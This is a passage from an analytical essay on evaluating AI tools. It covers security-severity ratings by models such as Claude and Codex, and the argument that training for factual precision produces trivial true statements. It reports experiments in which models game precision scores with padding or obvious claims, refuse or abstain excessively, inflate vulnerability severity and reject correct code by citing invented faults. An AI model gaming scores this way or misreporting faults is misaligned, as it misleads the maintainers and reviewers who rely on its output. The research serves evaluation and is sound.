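With the simplest weights, each disagreement counts as the number of levels between the two ratings. The disagreement expected by chance is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, the tool that marks 20 findings critical would disagree with the experts 23% of the time by chance (20% × 95% + 80% × 5%). It actually disagrees 15% of the time, so its kappa is 1 − 15 ÷ 23 = 0.35. The weights cancel out here because only two labels appear.

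A tool that gives every finding the same label gets a low kappa, but kappa doesn't distinguish ratings that are too high from ratings that are too low. It would be the same if the tool and the experts swapped ratings. A fair report therefore also needs the share of findings the tool rated too high and the share it rated too low.

### How far human experts agree

All of these measures assume the experts' ratings are correct. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* by asking 196 CVSS users to score four security problems each. One was an Adobe Acrobat flaw triggered by a malformed document, much like the malicious color profile. The official examples call this a local attack. About 60% agreed, and 40% chose "network", the change that moved the color profile bug from low to medium. On a similar flaw in the Chrome browser,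 for which "network" is the official answer, they split 70 to 30.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same problems again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. If this means that they changed at least one of four independent ratings, an expert had about a 25% chance of changing any given rating.

Typical vulnerabilities may be easier to rate, because Wunder and colleagues picked types that experts had found troublesome. Participants also said about ten people usually take part in an assessment at work, and a group may rate more consistently than one person answering a survey. But an older survey by Holm and Afridi, which mostly used randomly chosen vulnerabilities, found that 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the main public source of CVSS scores. A benchmark that uses one person's rating as ground truth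 therefore can't distinguish a model that is right 85% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time, unless its cases are unusually clear.

### Predicting CVSS scores from text

Most tests of AI severity ratings use public vulnerability records. CTIBench, a 2024 benchmark of security knowledge, had a task where models worked out CVSS scores from short descriptions. Later studies have mostly kept this format, and *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) summarizes several of them. In one, GPT-4o was off by 0.61 points on average after seeing 24 examples, and models trained specifically for the task did better when they had enough labeled data. In another, language models were better at rating attack vector and attack complexity, while simpler statistical models were better at rating the three kinds of impact.

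An average error of 0.61 doesn't show whether the model's scores were too high or too low, or how often they put a vulnerability in the wrong severity level. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) gives more useful figures. Its best system, a small model with extra training, got the severity level right for 69.9% of vulnerabilities and all eight inputs right for 48.8%. A much simpler method based on word frequencies came within five percentage points on each task, so much of the result seems to depend on familiar phrases in the descriptions.

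Those descriptions are also easier to judge than real reports because somebody has usually already confirmed that the vulnerability exists and removed the reporter's speculation. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 full reports from Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws. The vendor and the reporter had agreed on a severity score for each report, and the sample kept the original mix of severity levels. With prompting alone, the best model matched the agreed level in 49.6% of cases, while always answering "medium" would have matched 39.2%.

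Most of the errors overestimated severity. The models scored between 45% and 91% of the reports too high, depending on the model and prompt. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. The models were old, including GPT-4o and several small ones, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

The explanation for the errors may stay true for longer. According to the bug bounty study by Feng and colleagues, models treat possible damage as if the report had demonstrated it, mistake serious damage for a change in scope, and assume the worst case when information is missing. The added claims about passwords and altered data in the earlier table would trigger the first of these errors. One plausible route to serious damage is enough to justify a high rating, and reports rarely contain enough information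 to confidently rule out every such route, as a low rating requires.

A newer model made the same kind of mistake in a follow-up with four reports. One report showed that a user could change an account's e-mail address without entering a password. The model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers restructured the report to separate claims from observed effects, the score fell to 4.2. But the published scores for three of the four reports conflicted, so the correct score isn't always clear.

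### Valid report or not?

A reviewer first has to decide whether a report deserves any security response. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 public HackerOne reports and asked whether each was valid. Invalid reports included spam and reports without a reproducible problem, but also real bugs with no security impact and real findings outside a program's scope. GPT-5 was right on 82% of the test reports but recognized only 28% of the invalid ones. Since about 86% of the collection was valid, accepting every report would have been more accurate.

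The mix of reports matters even more if a maintainer wants to use such a model. Curl confirms only about 15% of the reports it receives as vulnerabilities. If GPT-5's error rates stayed the same there, it would accept about 75 of every 100 reports, of which 14 would be vulnerabilities, and its accuracy would fall to 37%. The real rates would differ because curl's reports aren't like the ones HackerOne publishes, but an 82% score is still a poor guide to how accurately a model would judge the reports a project receives.

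GPT-5 also received only the text of each report, without the other information a human reviewer would have. In one case, a report correctly showed that a website revealed a file path, but the reviewer took no action because the site was outside the program. Zheng and colleagues found that giving models a list of common reasons for rejection, with examples, helped them recognize invalid reports about leaked information.

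### Claude's ratings and the reviewers' ratings

Anthropic seems to have published more data on its model's severity ratings than other AI companies have. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026), security contractors agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 reports and came within one level in 98%. For this sample, Anthropic sent the contractors the bugs it considered most severe.

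Anthropic (2026) published a larger comparison in November. Six outside security firms had reviewed these 1,868 findings.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's severity ratings matched the firms' exactly in 88% of cases, compared with 65% if it had always answered "high". Weighted kappa, counting one point of disagreement for each level between the two ratings, is about 0.77, which is good agreement. Claude rated 9% of the findings higher than the firms did and 3% lower. The errors were concentrated at the top of the severity scale. Claude recognized 90% of the findings that the firms called critical, but the firms agreed with only 56% of Claude's critical ratings.

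These numbers look better than they should because of how the findings were selected. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that people had reviewed 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. The reviewers confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so Claude had apparently overrated 493 real findings. The November table contains only 57 findings that Claude rated high or critical and the firms rated medium or low.

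Most of the downgraded findings are therefore missing from the table, probably because it covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger. The ledger lists findings that the company has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to severe ones, so a finding that a firm downgraded was less likely to be listed. Among real findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms also chose one of those two ratings 96% of the time in the November table, but reviewers did so only 69% of the time in May. Improvements to Claude could explain some of the gap, but not the missing cases. The May figure is the better guide to how often reviewers agree with Claude's high ratings.

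The reviewers may also have seen Claude's rating before choosing their own, and neither account rules this out. That could explain why they matched Claude's ratings more often than CVSS users seem to match their own earlier ones, although clearer cases or a simpler scale could also have contributed.

### What maintainers thought of the same ratings

Agreement was much lower when the comparison ratings came from the projects themselves. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports figures from Echo, a software security company, on the 27 findings that had CVE identifiers by late May. Mythos had rated 8 of them critical, but maintainers and independent scorers left only one at that level. They lowered 13 of the 27 ratings, raised one and kept 13. Because 16 of the final ratings were high, rating every finding "high" would have matched 16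 of them, compared with 13 for Mythos.

Twenty-seven cases is a small sample, but a later count supports the same conclusion. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) covers the findings on Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Echo and Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, both sell security products, so they have some interest in the result, but they used ratings that Anthropic and the projects had published.

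Anthropic attributes such gaps to project-specific rules that Claude can't see when it rates a finding. Two of Echo's examples support this. Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs long automated processes, as critical, but the maintainers gave it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Mythos also rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO as critical. A security firm rated it high, and the maintainers rated it medium because the attack required the system's master key and allowed only reading. Both attacks required access that attackers rarely have, which can't be determined from the code alone.

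Missing context may not explain all of Claude's severity errors. Garrity (2026) points out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger gives the final severity levels but not the CVSS inputs behind them. Without those inputs, outsiders can't tell whether Claude usually misjudges the privileges an attack requires, exaggerates its impact or makes some other mistake.

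### OpenAI's figure for Codex Security

OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities. OpenAI reports that during the tool's trial period, the rate of findings with over-reported severity fell by more than 90% and the false positive rate fell by more than half. It is right to track these two rates separately, and a 90% fall in over-reported severity, if real, would save users a lot of work.

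But OpenAI doesn't say what the starting rate was, how many findings there were or who decided which ratings were too high. The fall could be from 50% to 5% or from 5% to 0.5%. OpenAI also gives no figure for underrated findings. Readers can't judge the improvement without that figure, because a tool that labeled everything low would eliminate over-reported severity.

Codex Security also writes a threat model for each project, which users can edit, and refines it when they change a finding's severity. This could correct mistakes like the one Claude made with Temporal. But ratings on the same projects may then improve because the tool has learned one team's preferences, so a fair test would include projects it hasn't analyzed.

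### What a good test set needs

A test set should include each project's threat model, since neither people nor models can apply rules they haven't been given. CNCF advises maintainers to publish a threat model and ask a language model which parts of it, if any, a reported flaw would violate. An evaluator could also present the same crash twice, once with a threat model in which any user can trigger it and once with one in which only the administrator can. A model that gives both versions the same label isn't using the threat model.

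The set also needs many real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities. Only one of the 240 reports in the Huntr benchmark has a severity of "none", so the benchmark barely tests this distinction. OSS Scanner correctly rated the severity of at least four of the five findings that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities. A test limited to those five would have missed the scanner's main fault, which was reporting ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

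Known duplicates belong in the set too, along with the project's earlier reports, so the model has a fair chance of recognizing them. Duplicates are easy to overlook in the usual statistics. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company's true positive rate counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix. In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after learning that many of its reported findings duplicated one another. A severity rating for a duplicate may be accurate, but the most useful answer is a link to the earlier report.

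The maintainers' final severity decisions are the best available reference answers, because maintainers know the project's rules and have to do the work. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy generally defers to them when they disagree with the company about severity. The evaluator should use decisions made after the model's training ended, because the model may otherwise reproduce a published score from its training data.

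These labels are also biased, because maintainers usually give a severity only when they publish an advisory. Most reports that they rejected, haven't reached or fixed quietly therefore have no label. By November 2, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported. If they fix the worst ones first, a test built from published advisories will contain too many severe cases.

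Overloaded maintainers may dismiss borderline vulnerabilities, and money can also affect a label. On a platform that pays more for severe flaws, the reporter has a reason to argue for a higher score, and on Huntr both sides agree on the final score. Zheng and colleagues compared similar reports with different verdicts and found that reporters with better reputations tended to get more favorable ones. A model trained to reproduce such verdicts could learn to rely on the reporter's name.

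An evaluator can reduce these problems by having two experts rate a sample of the findings without seeing the model's answer, the reporter's name or each other's ratings. If they agree on only 75% of the findings, a model that matches one of them 75% of the time is doing about as well as the test can measure. The evaluator could then score the disputed findings separately and accept either expert's answer.

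## Does optimizing for accuracy alone produce useless truths?

Hallucination and useless truth are separate failures, but reducing one might still increase the other. If developers train a model only to avoid false statements, it may learn to make statements that are true because they say very little. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The less a statement says, the likelier it is to be true.
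2. A score that counts only truth doesn't reward a model for saying more.
3. Training shifts a model toward whatever raises its score.
4. So training on truth alone favors safe, empty or obvious claims.

"Accuracy" here means factual precision, the share of a model's claims that are true. Developers also use the word for the share of questions a model answers correctly, but the argument is much weaker for that measure.

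### Why saying less is safer

The first premise follows from the rules of probability. "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" can't be more likely than "It will rain on Friday", because the longer forecast is true only if the shorter one is. The philosopher Karl Popper used this kind of example in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) to argue that scientists can't be looking for the most probable theories. A scientist who wanted only high probability would do best to say almost nothing, because a theory with more content rules out more possibilities and so is more likely to be wrong.

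The philosopher Isaac Levi built a theory of rational belief around this problem in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). Levi's inquirer wants to avoid error but also to gain information, and must decide how much risk of error the information is worth. Someone who cared only about avoiding error would never accept anything the evidence left open.

In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster found that people often preferred a narrow estimate that just missed the true figure to a much wider one that contained it. A score based only on truth would give the wide estimate full marks and the narrow one zero.

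Another reason obscure details are risky for language models is that they rarely appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues analyze models that have finished only the first stage of training, learning to imitate a large collection of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that collection appear only once, such a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that many documents repeat are much safer, but readers are more likely to know them already.

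But a safe claim can still surprise the reader, because the model may have evidence the reader lacks. A code-reviewing model that runs a program and finds that it charges a test customer twice can be almost certain of the bug, even if the programmer didn't know about it. The argument therefore applies best to a model that can't look anything up or test anything, and has to choose among claims it already holds with more or less confidence.

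### Two claims and one score

Suppose a model could make two claims in response to an open-ended request. Claim A has a 0.99 probability of being true and is worth 0.1 to the reader if true. Claim B has a 0.7 probability of being true and is worth 5 if true. The last column of the table subtracts 0.2 for each claim the reader must read and check.

| What the model states | Expected factual precision | Expected value | Value after reading costs |
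|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.99 | 0.099 | −0.10 |
| B alone | 0.70 | 3.5 | 3.30 |
| A and B | 0.845 | 3.599 | 3.20 |
| B and nine claims like A | 0.961 | 4.391 | 2.39 |

A score based on precision ranks A alone first, although A alone is worth only about a thirty-sixth as much as A and B together, ignoring the effort of reading. Once we subtract that effort, A alone has negative value. This example ignores the harm that a false claim can do. Before we subtract the effort of reading, a false B would have to do harm worth about 11.7, more than twice the benefit of a true B, for the reader to be better off without B.

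Adding a claim raises expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be true than the existing claims are on average. A model can therefore improve its score by leaving out doubtful claims, which shortens the answer, or by adding safe ones, which lengthens it. The last row of the table shows the second method, which keeps the risky claim and gives the reader nine more claims to read.

### Gaming a precision score

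Trivial claims raise precision scores. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to write bad biographies and scored the results with FActScore, the measure of factual precision described earlier. They wrote sample biographies of five people in two styles, one that stated the obvious and one that repeated easy facts in different words. They then used a small language model, Mistral 7B, to generate training data in each style.

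| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2's statements of the obvious scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies, though GPT-2 is a much weaker model from 2019. In another test, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues changed about half of the true claims in ordinary biographies into false ones and added trivial sentences. With enough of these sentences, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

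Core, their correction, chooses which claims to check. It gives each claim a weight of −log P, where P is the probability somebody would assign it knowing only generic facts, such as that the subject is a person. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 99% gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 1% gets 4.6. Core then picks the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another, ignoring any that follow from the generic facts. This removes most of the benefit of repeating claims or stating trivial ones, and lowers the scores of ordinary biographies by only about four points.

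Researchers had trained these models to give trivial answers, so the experiment shows that the score can be gamed, but not that a model would learn to game it. The amount that trivial answers raise the score also varies. With another checker, SAFE, stating the obvious raised Mistral's score on biographies from 61.7% to 84.8%. On medical questions, where its ordinary answers already scored 83.4%, the gain was only 0.2 points.

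A more accurate model therefore gains less precision by making only trivial claims. If claim B in the worked example had a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.7, stating both claims would give an expected precision of 0.985, only half a percentage point below stating A alone. If this argument is right, output should be most trivial when the model is often wrong or when nobody can be sure about the subject.

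### Training a model on precision

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this directly. It trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores came from VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks them against web search results.

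They trained versions of the model with different rewards and tested them on six sets of open-ended factual questions. GPT-4o also compared each answer with the original model's answer and picked the more helpful one. A win rate below 50% means GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answer.

| Reward | Precision | True claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
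| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of true claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Training on precision made the answers much more accurate but somewhat less helpful, as the argument predicts. The number of true claims rose by more than a quarter, so the answers hadn't become emptier. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues attribute the drop in helpfulness to less relevant facts. Adding a reward for detail made this worse, and on closer inspection, they found the model was adding general statements that were true but irrelevant.

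In their early experiments, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. A fact-checker would have approved nearly all of the answer, although most of it wasn't about Wildes.

The reward may explain why the answers grew. It was the number of true claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added the one to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalizes short answers. A single true claim scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, while 30 true claims out of 30 score 30 ÷ 31 = 0.97. Precision alone would score both answers 1, so it wouldn't have rewarded the model for writing more.

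An earlier stage of the same project did shorten the answers. The researchers had the original model write ten answers to each question and trained it on the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while true claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. GPT-4o still preferred the shorter answers 51% of the time, so losing a quarter of the true claims apparently didn't harm the reader, and some of those claims may have been useless.

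In another version, they trained the model on pairs of answers that differed in precision but were similar in length, so that it wouldn't learn to write less. Precision reached 67.8%, but the win rate fell to 37.8%. Because the model had less opportunity to gain precision by cutting, it seems to have gained it in ways that made its answers worse.

These results come from one small model. Another model judged helpfulness, and no human readers checked its ratings. The loss from training on precision was also modest, and adding a reward for relevance reversed it, raising the win rate by about 11 points while lowering precision by only 1.6 points.

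### Deleting claims until little is left

Some methods leave the model as it is and remove doubtful claims from its answers. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced one of these, conformal factuality, in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). It promises that an answer will contain no false claims at least, say, 95% of the time. A typical version works as follows:

1. Collect some questions for which people or another model can check the answers.
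2. Split each answer into claims and have a program give each claim a confidence score.
3. For each question, find the lowest cutoff at which every remaining claim is true.
4. Choose a cutoff strict enough for about 95% of these questions.
5. In new answers, delete every claim that scores below the cutoff.

An answer with no claims left contains no false ones, so it counts as a success. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measures how often this happens. The models searched Wikipedia in up to three rounds before answering, and each round could use the previous round's results. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on two sets of questions.

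| Questions and target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Remaining answers with no unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 80% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 70.3% |
| Natural Questions, 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA, 80% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA, 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

On Natural Questions, the method met its 95% target with a success rate of 96.4%, but about nine in ten answers were blank. The few that remained were hardly more reliable than those at the 80% target. On TriviaQA, the filter improved the remaining answers but still blanked half of the total.

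Part of this loss comes from the small size of the experiment. Rehman and Yeh used 30 questions at a time to set the cutoff. The formula adds one to the number of questions, multiplies by 0.95 and rounds up. For 30 questions the result is 30 (31 × 0.95 = 29.45), so the cutoff had to suit even the hardest question. With 1,000 questions, it would not have had to suit the 49 hardest. The confidence score was also crude, since it measured how closely a claim resembled the search results. A filter that can't distinguish true claims from false ones has to delete many of both.

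Better scoring doesn't seem to remove the problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tried several kinds of score on biographies, mathematics problems and search queries. At high targets, the filter kept few of the true claims whichever score it used, and it often produced empty or vacuous answers. The researchers also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. The filter could still meet its target if the questions used to set the cutoff also contained enough of these false claims, but it then left many more answers blank.

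Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, had already noted that the filter can remove many valuable and accurate claims. They train a better confidence score and lower the guaranteed certainty for an answer when a stronger guarantee would delete too much of it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), however, reports that the original method kept a significant share of the text, which is plausible for lower targets and easier questions.

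A model can also learn to do this trimming. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Mistral 7B write biographies and rate its confidence in each fact. They removed the least certain facts until the rest met a chosen level of accuracy, then trained the model on the results so that users could request a level. When they asked for complete accuracy, 23.6% of the biographies contained no errors, compared with none before training. When they asked for 90% accuracy, only 12.6% met the target. The model probably wrote much less when asked for complete accuracy, and a short biography is easier to get entirely right.

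Training also let the model state slightly more facts at the same level of accuracy. But Gong and colleagues measure informativeness by counting facts, whether or not they are correct, so "he was a person" counts as much as the subject's greatest achievement. Their results show that asking for more certainty reduces detail, but they don't show whether the lost details mattered.

The filtering experiments support the "empty" part of the conclusion much better than the "obvious" part. A filter can only remove content, so it can't add trivia to an answer. Rehman and Yeh's checker also counted irrelevant claims as failures, which favored removing those as well.

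### When the question fixes the answer

On many of the tests that developers care most about, a model can't raise its score with true but useless statements, because each question determines what the answer has to contain. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", a model gets no credit for replying that Australia is a country. The score is the share of questions that the model gets right, so a response that doesn't answer the question counts the same as a wrong answer.

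Such tests push models toward specific falsehoods rather than vague truths, because they reward guessing over abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. Their example is a question about a date, where the usual grading favors a bluff such as "September 30" over "Sometime in autumn". They published a later version of this work as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a title that is almost the reverse of the hypothesis examined here.

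"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes a remedy that could bring back vague but true answers. It would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each mistake. At *t* = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. If a model gives the exact date a 30% chance of being right and "in autumn" a 95% chance, only "in autumn" exceeds the threshold.

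| Grading rule | "September 30" | "Sometime in autumn" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date required, no penalty | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Season accepted, nine-point penalty | 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6.0 | 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 | 0 |

The second rule makes the vague answer the best choice. That seems right here, since a reader is better off with the correct season than with a date that is probably wrong. But the same rule would also give a full point to "Sometime in the year", which is certain to be true. Kalai and colleagues want a model to give "the most useful response in which it is at least *t* confident". A grader would need some measure of usefulness to enforce the "most useful" requirement.

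*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) builds informativeness into the reward. The question "Where was Barack Obama born?" has several correct answers, including the United States, Honolulu, and the Kapiolani Medical Center in Honolulu. *InFact* ranks the correct answers to each question from most to least informative and gives an answer at rank *j* a reward of 1 ÷ √*j*. Abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1.

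Suppose the hospital, the city and the country have ranks 1, 2 and 3, so naming them correctly earns 1, 0.71 and 0.58 points, and a wrong answer loses one point. If the model's answer for the country has a 99% probability of being right, naming the country has an expected reward of 0.99 × 0.58 − 0.01 = 0.56. Naming the hospital has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the hospital is right, so the model should name the hospital if *p* is more than about 78%. If every correct answer earned one point, *p* would need to be at least 99%.

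Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer answers with higher rewards raised both accuracy and informativeness. On questions that can be answered at several levels of detail, the share of correct answers rose from 61.1% to 74.8%, and a score that also reflects detail rose from 53.4% to 64.2%. On TriviaQA, the share of the model's answers that were correct rose from 53.5% to 70.1%. The model also declined more questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 53.5% to 47.2%.

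Cohen and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Their results show that a model can improve on both when it starts out guessing too much and giving less detail than it could. But they didn't reward any version of the model for truth alone, so they didn't test what that would do. The first premise still holds for any single question, because the hospital can't be more likely to be correct than the country.

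Rewarding informativeness can also go wrong. In a sample of 200 mistakes, 13% were answers that had become significantly longer. Cohen and colleagues suspect the model had learned to treat length as a sign of information.

Research questions often allow a wider range of correct answers than trivia questions do. Most of the Gemini agent's correct proofs for the Erdős problems settled a version that nobody intended, even though the problems appeared to fix the answer. So even a fixed question allows useless truths if its wording permits an easy reading, although nobody has shown that training on correctness led the model to choose that reading.

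### How far training goes

The third premise is right about the direction in which training pushes a model, but it doesn't establish how far the model will move. For example, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward that, on short questions, gives one point for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and nothing for a wrong answer. A model could get a perfect score by replying "I don't know" to every question, which would be honest but useless.

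The trained model, Qwen3-8B, didn't do this. It declined 55.2% of the questions on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% on GPQA, a test of advanced science. The share it answered correctly fell by less than 15% in relative terms, so most of the refusals must have replaced wrong answers. According to the paper, keeping the answers it was confident about and declining the rest was the easiest way to raise the reward with little change in behavior. As is common in reinforcement learning, the experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues included a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a weaker penalty or longer training, the model might have declined more questions.

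Developers can also control the result by changing how much they reward abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward greatly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models.

For the models that people use every day, developers typically also collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as a reward. People rarely prefer an empty answer, so this works against the tendency toward true but useless answers. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so this training can reward a plausible made-up answer over an admission of ignorance.

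"Accuracy alone" describes how outputs are filtered and products are compared more realistically than it describes training. A company may train a model on many goals and then delete every sentence that a fact-checker can't confirm, or choose between two products by their hallucination rates. In the earlier code review, the eight style remarks raised factual precision, so even without reinforcement learning, a manager who judged the tool by that score would have a reason to keep them.

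### How much of the argument survives

Optimizing for accuracy alone tends to produce useless truths under three conditions: the system is scored on the share of its claims that are true, it can choose what to talk about, and it has no way to get better evidence. It will then say less or, if the score penalizes short answers, pad its answer with safe material. The evidence for padding comes mainly from one training experiment on a small model. The evidence for saying less is broader, but much of it concerns filters that can only delete text.

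The argument that optimizing for accuracy alone produces useless truths is weak for questions with a fixed answer, where the usual scoring encourages guessing. It also gets weaker as models improve, because a model that is nearly always right gains little accuracy by saying only obvious things.

Useless truths can also seem to be increasing when they aren't. Valid but unwanted comments grew as a share of CodeRabbit's rejected comments mainly because invalid ones became rarer. A team that has eliminated most of its tool's false comments will notice the trivial ones more, even if there are no more of them than before.

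None of these experiments involved code review or security reports. A direct test would train two copies of the same reviewer, rewarding one for the share of its comments that are true and the other for the time its comments save. It would then compare how many true but trivial comments each makes per change. Without such a test, nobody can say how many of the mislabeled bugs sent to curl, or of the style remarks in code reviews, result from training models to be accurate.

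## Other causes, and what reduces useless true outputs

Training for accuracy alone is only one possible cause of useless true outputs. A model told to find problems may report everything it can. It may not know the project's conventions, plans or threat model. The people who submit its findings may earn money or credit for each one. These causes can occur together, but different changes would help with each.

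| Explanation | Useless true findings should become rarer if |
|---|---|
| Training for accuracy alone | Developers also reward the model for being useful |
| Pressure for recall | Users ask the same model for only the most serious problems |
| Missing context | The same model gets the project's rules, plans and history |
| Incentives for volume | Reporters stop earning money or credit for each report |

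The accuracy explanation does not easily explain inflated severity. Every vulnerability is also a bug, so "this is a bug" is at least as likely to be true as "this is a vulnerability". A model trained only to avoid false statements should therefore call a doubtful case a bug. Anthropic's OSS Scanner labeled 36 real bugs in curl as vulnerabilities, so something else must have caused those labels.

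### Pressure to find something

CNCF suggests a prompt for maintainers to scan their own code, run once for each file on a list. It tells the model that it is competing in a "CTF" (capture the flag, a hacking contest in which the organizers plant flaws) and asks it to find a vulnerability in the file. This wording implies that every file contains a vulnerability, so a model could return 200 findings for 200 files even if only 5 have one. The extra findings do little harm if maintainers also follow CNCF's advice to have the model rank its findings and confirm them with working attacks, but they do more if an outsider skips those steps and submits the whole list.

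Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested how the wording of a request affects fault-finding. They gave five models short programming tasks with correct and faulty solutions, and asked whether each solution met the requirement. In one prompt they asked only for a yes or no. In another they also told the model to explain and fix the code if the answer was no. On HumanEval, a set of Python tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct solutions with the shorter prompt and 73% with the longer one. The increases were smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (26% to 36%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (26% to 34%).

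The longer prompt also reduced the share of faulty solutions that GPT-4o accepted from 2.4% to zero. A team that cares only about missed bugs might therefore prefer it, even though it produces far more false alarms.

This is good evidence that asking a model to find faults can lead it to report them, but most of the faults reported here were false. Nearly half of the explanations for rejecting correct code cited a logic error that didn't exist, and another 14% relied on a requirement the model had made up. Complaints about style or speed were rare. The models are also old by current standards. Real projects nearly always contain something a reviewer could improve, so asking for faults there would plausibly produce true but minor comments too.

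Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer instructions that ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, which changed how many real bugs it caught and how many spurious issues it raised. About a third of SWR-Bench's false positives were vague or overcautious, which also fits the recall explanation. CR-Bench fits it less well, because a model told to look again produced more noise but fewer comments overall.

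Recall pressure also doesn't fully explain OSS Scanner's labels. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that the scanner's report listed 23 ordinary bugs separately from the 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The scanner could have listed the 36 mislabeled findings as ordinary bugs too. General pressure to report something wouldn't explain why it called them vulnerabilities instead, though pressure to find vulnerabilities in particular might.

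### Context that the model lacks or ignores

If missing context makes comments useless, their usefulness should depend on facts that aren't in the code. CodeRabbit's out-of-scope comments fit this prediction, since about half of them occurred because the tool lacked information about open tickets or parallel changes.

However, access to the facts may not be enough. Lin and colleagues say CodeRabbit can consult a project's tickets and store lessons from developers' earlier feedback. Yet in one exchange, it recommended opening a ticket about an outdated library, and the developer replied that the ticket already existed and that they had asked CodeRabbit to create it.

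A fairer test is to give the same model more information. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 explore the whole project and run its code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. This supports missing information as an explanation for false comments. For comments that are true but unwanted, the relevant information is often a decision or a preference, which a model can't discover by running the program.

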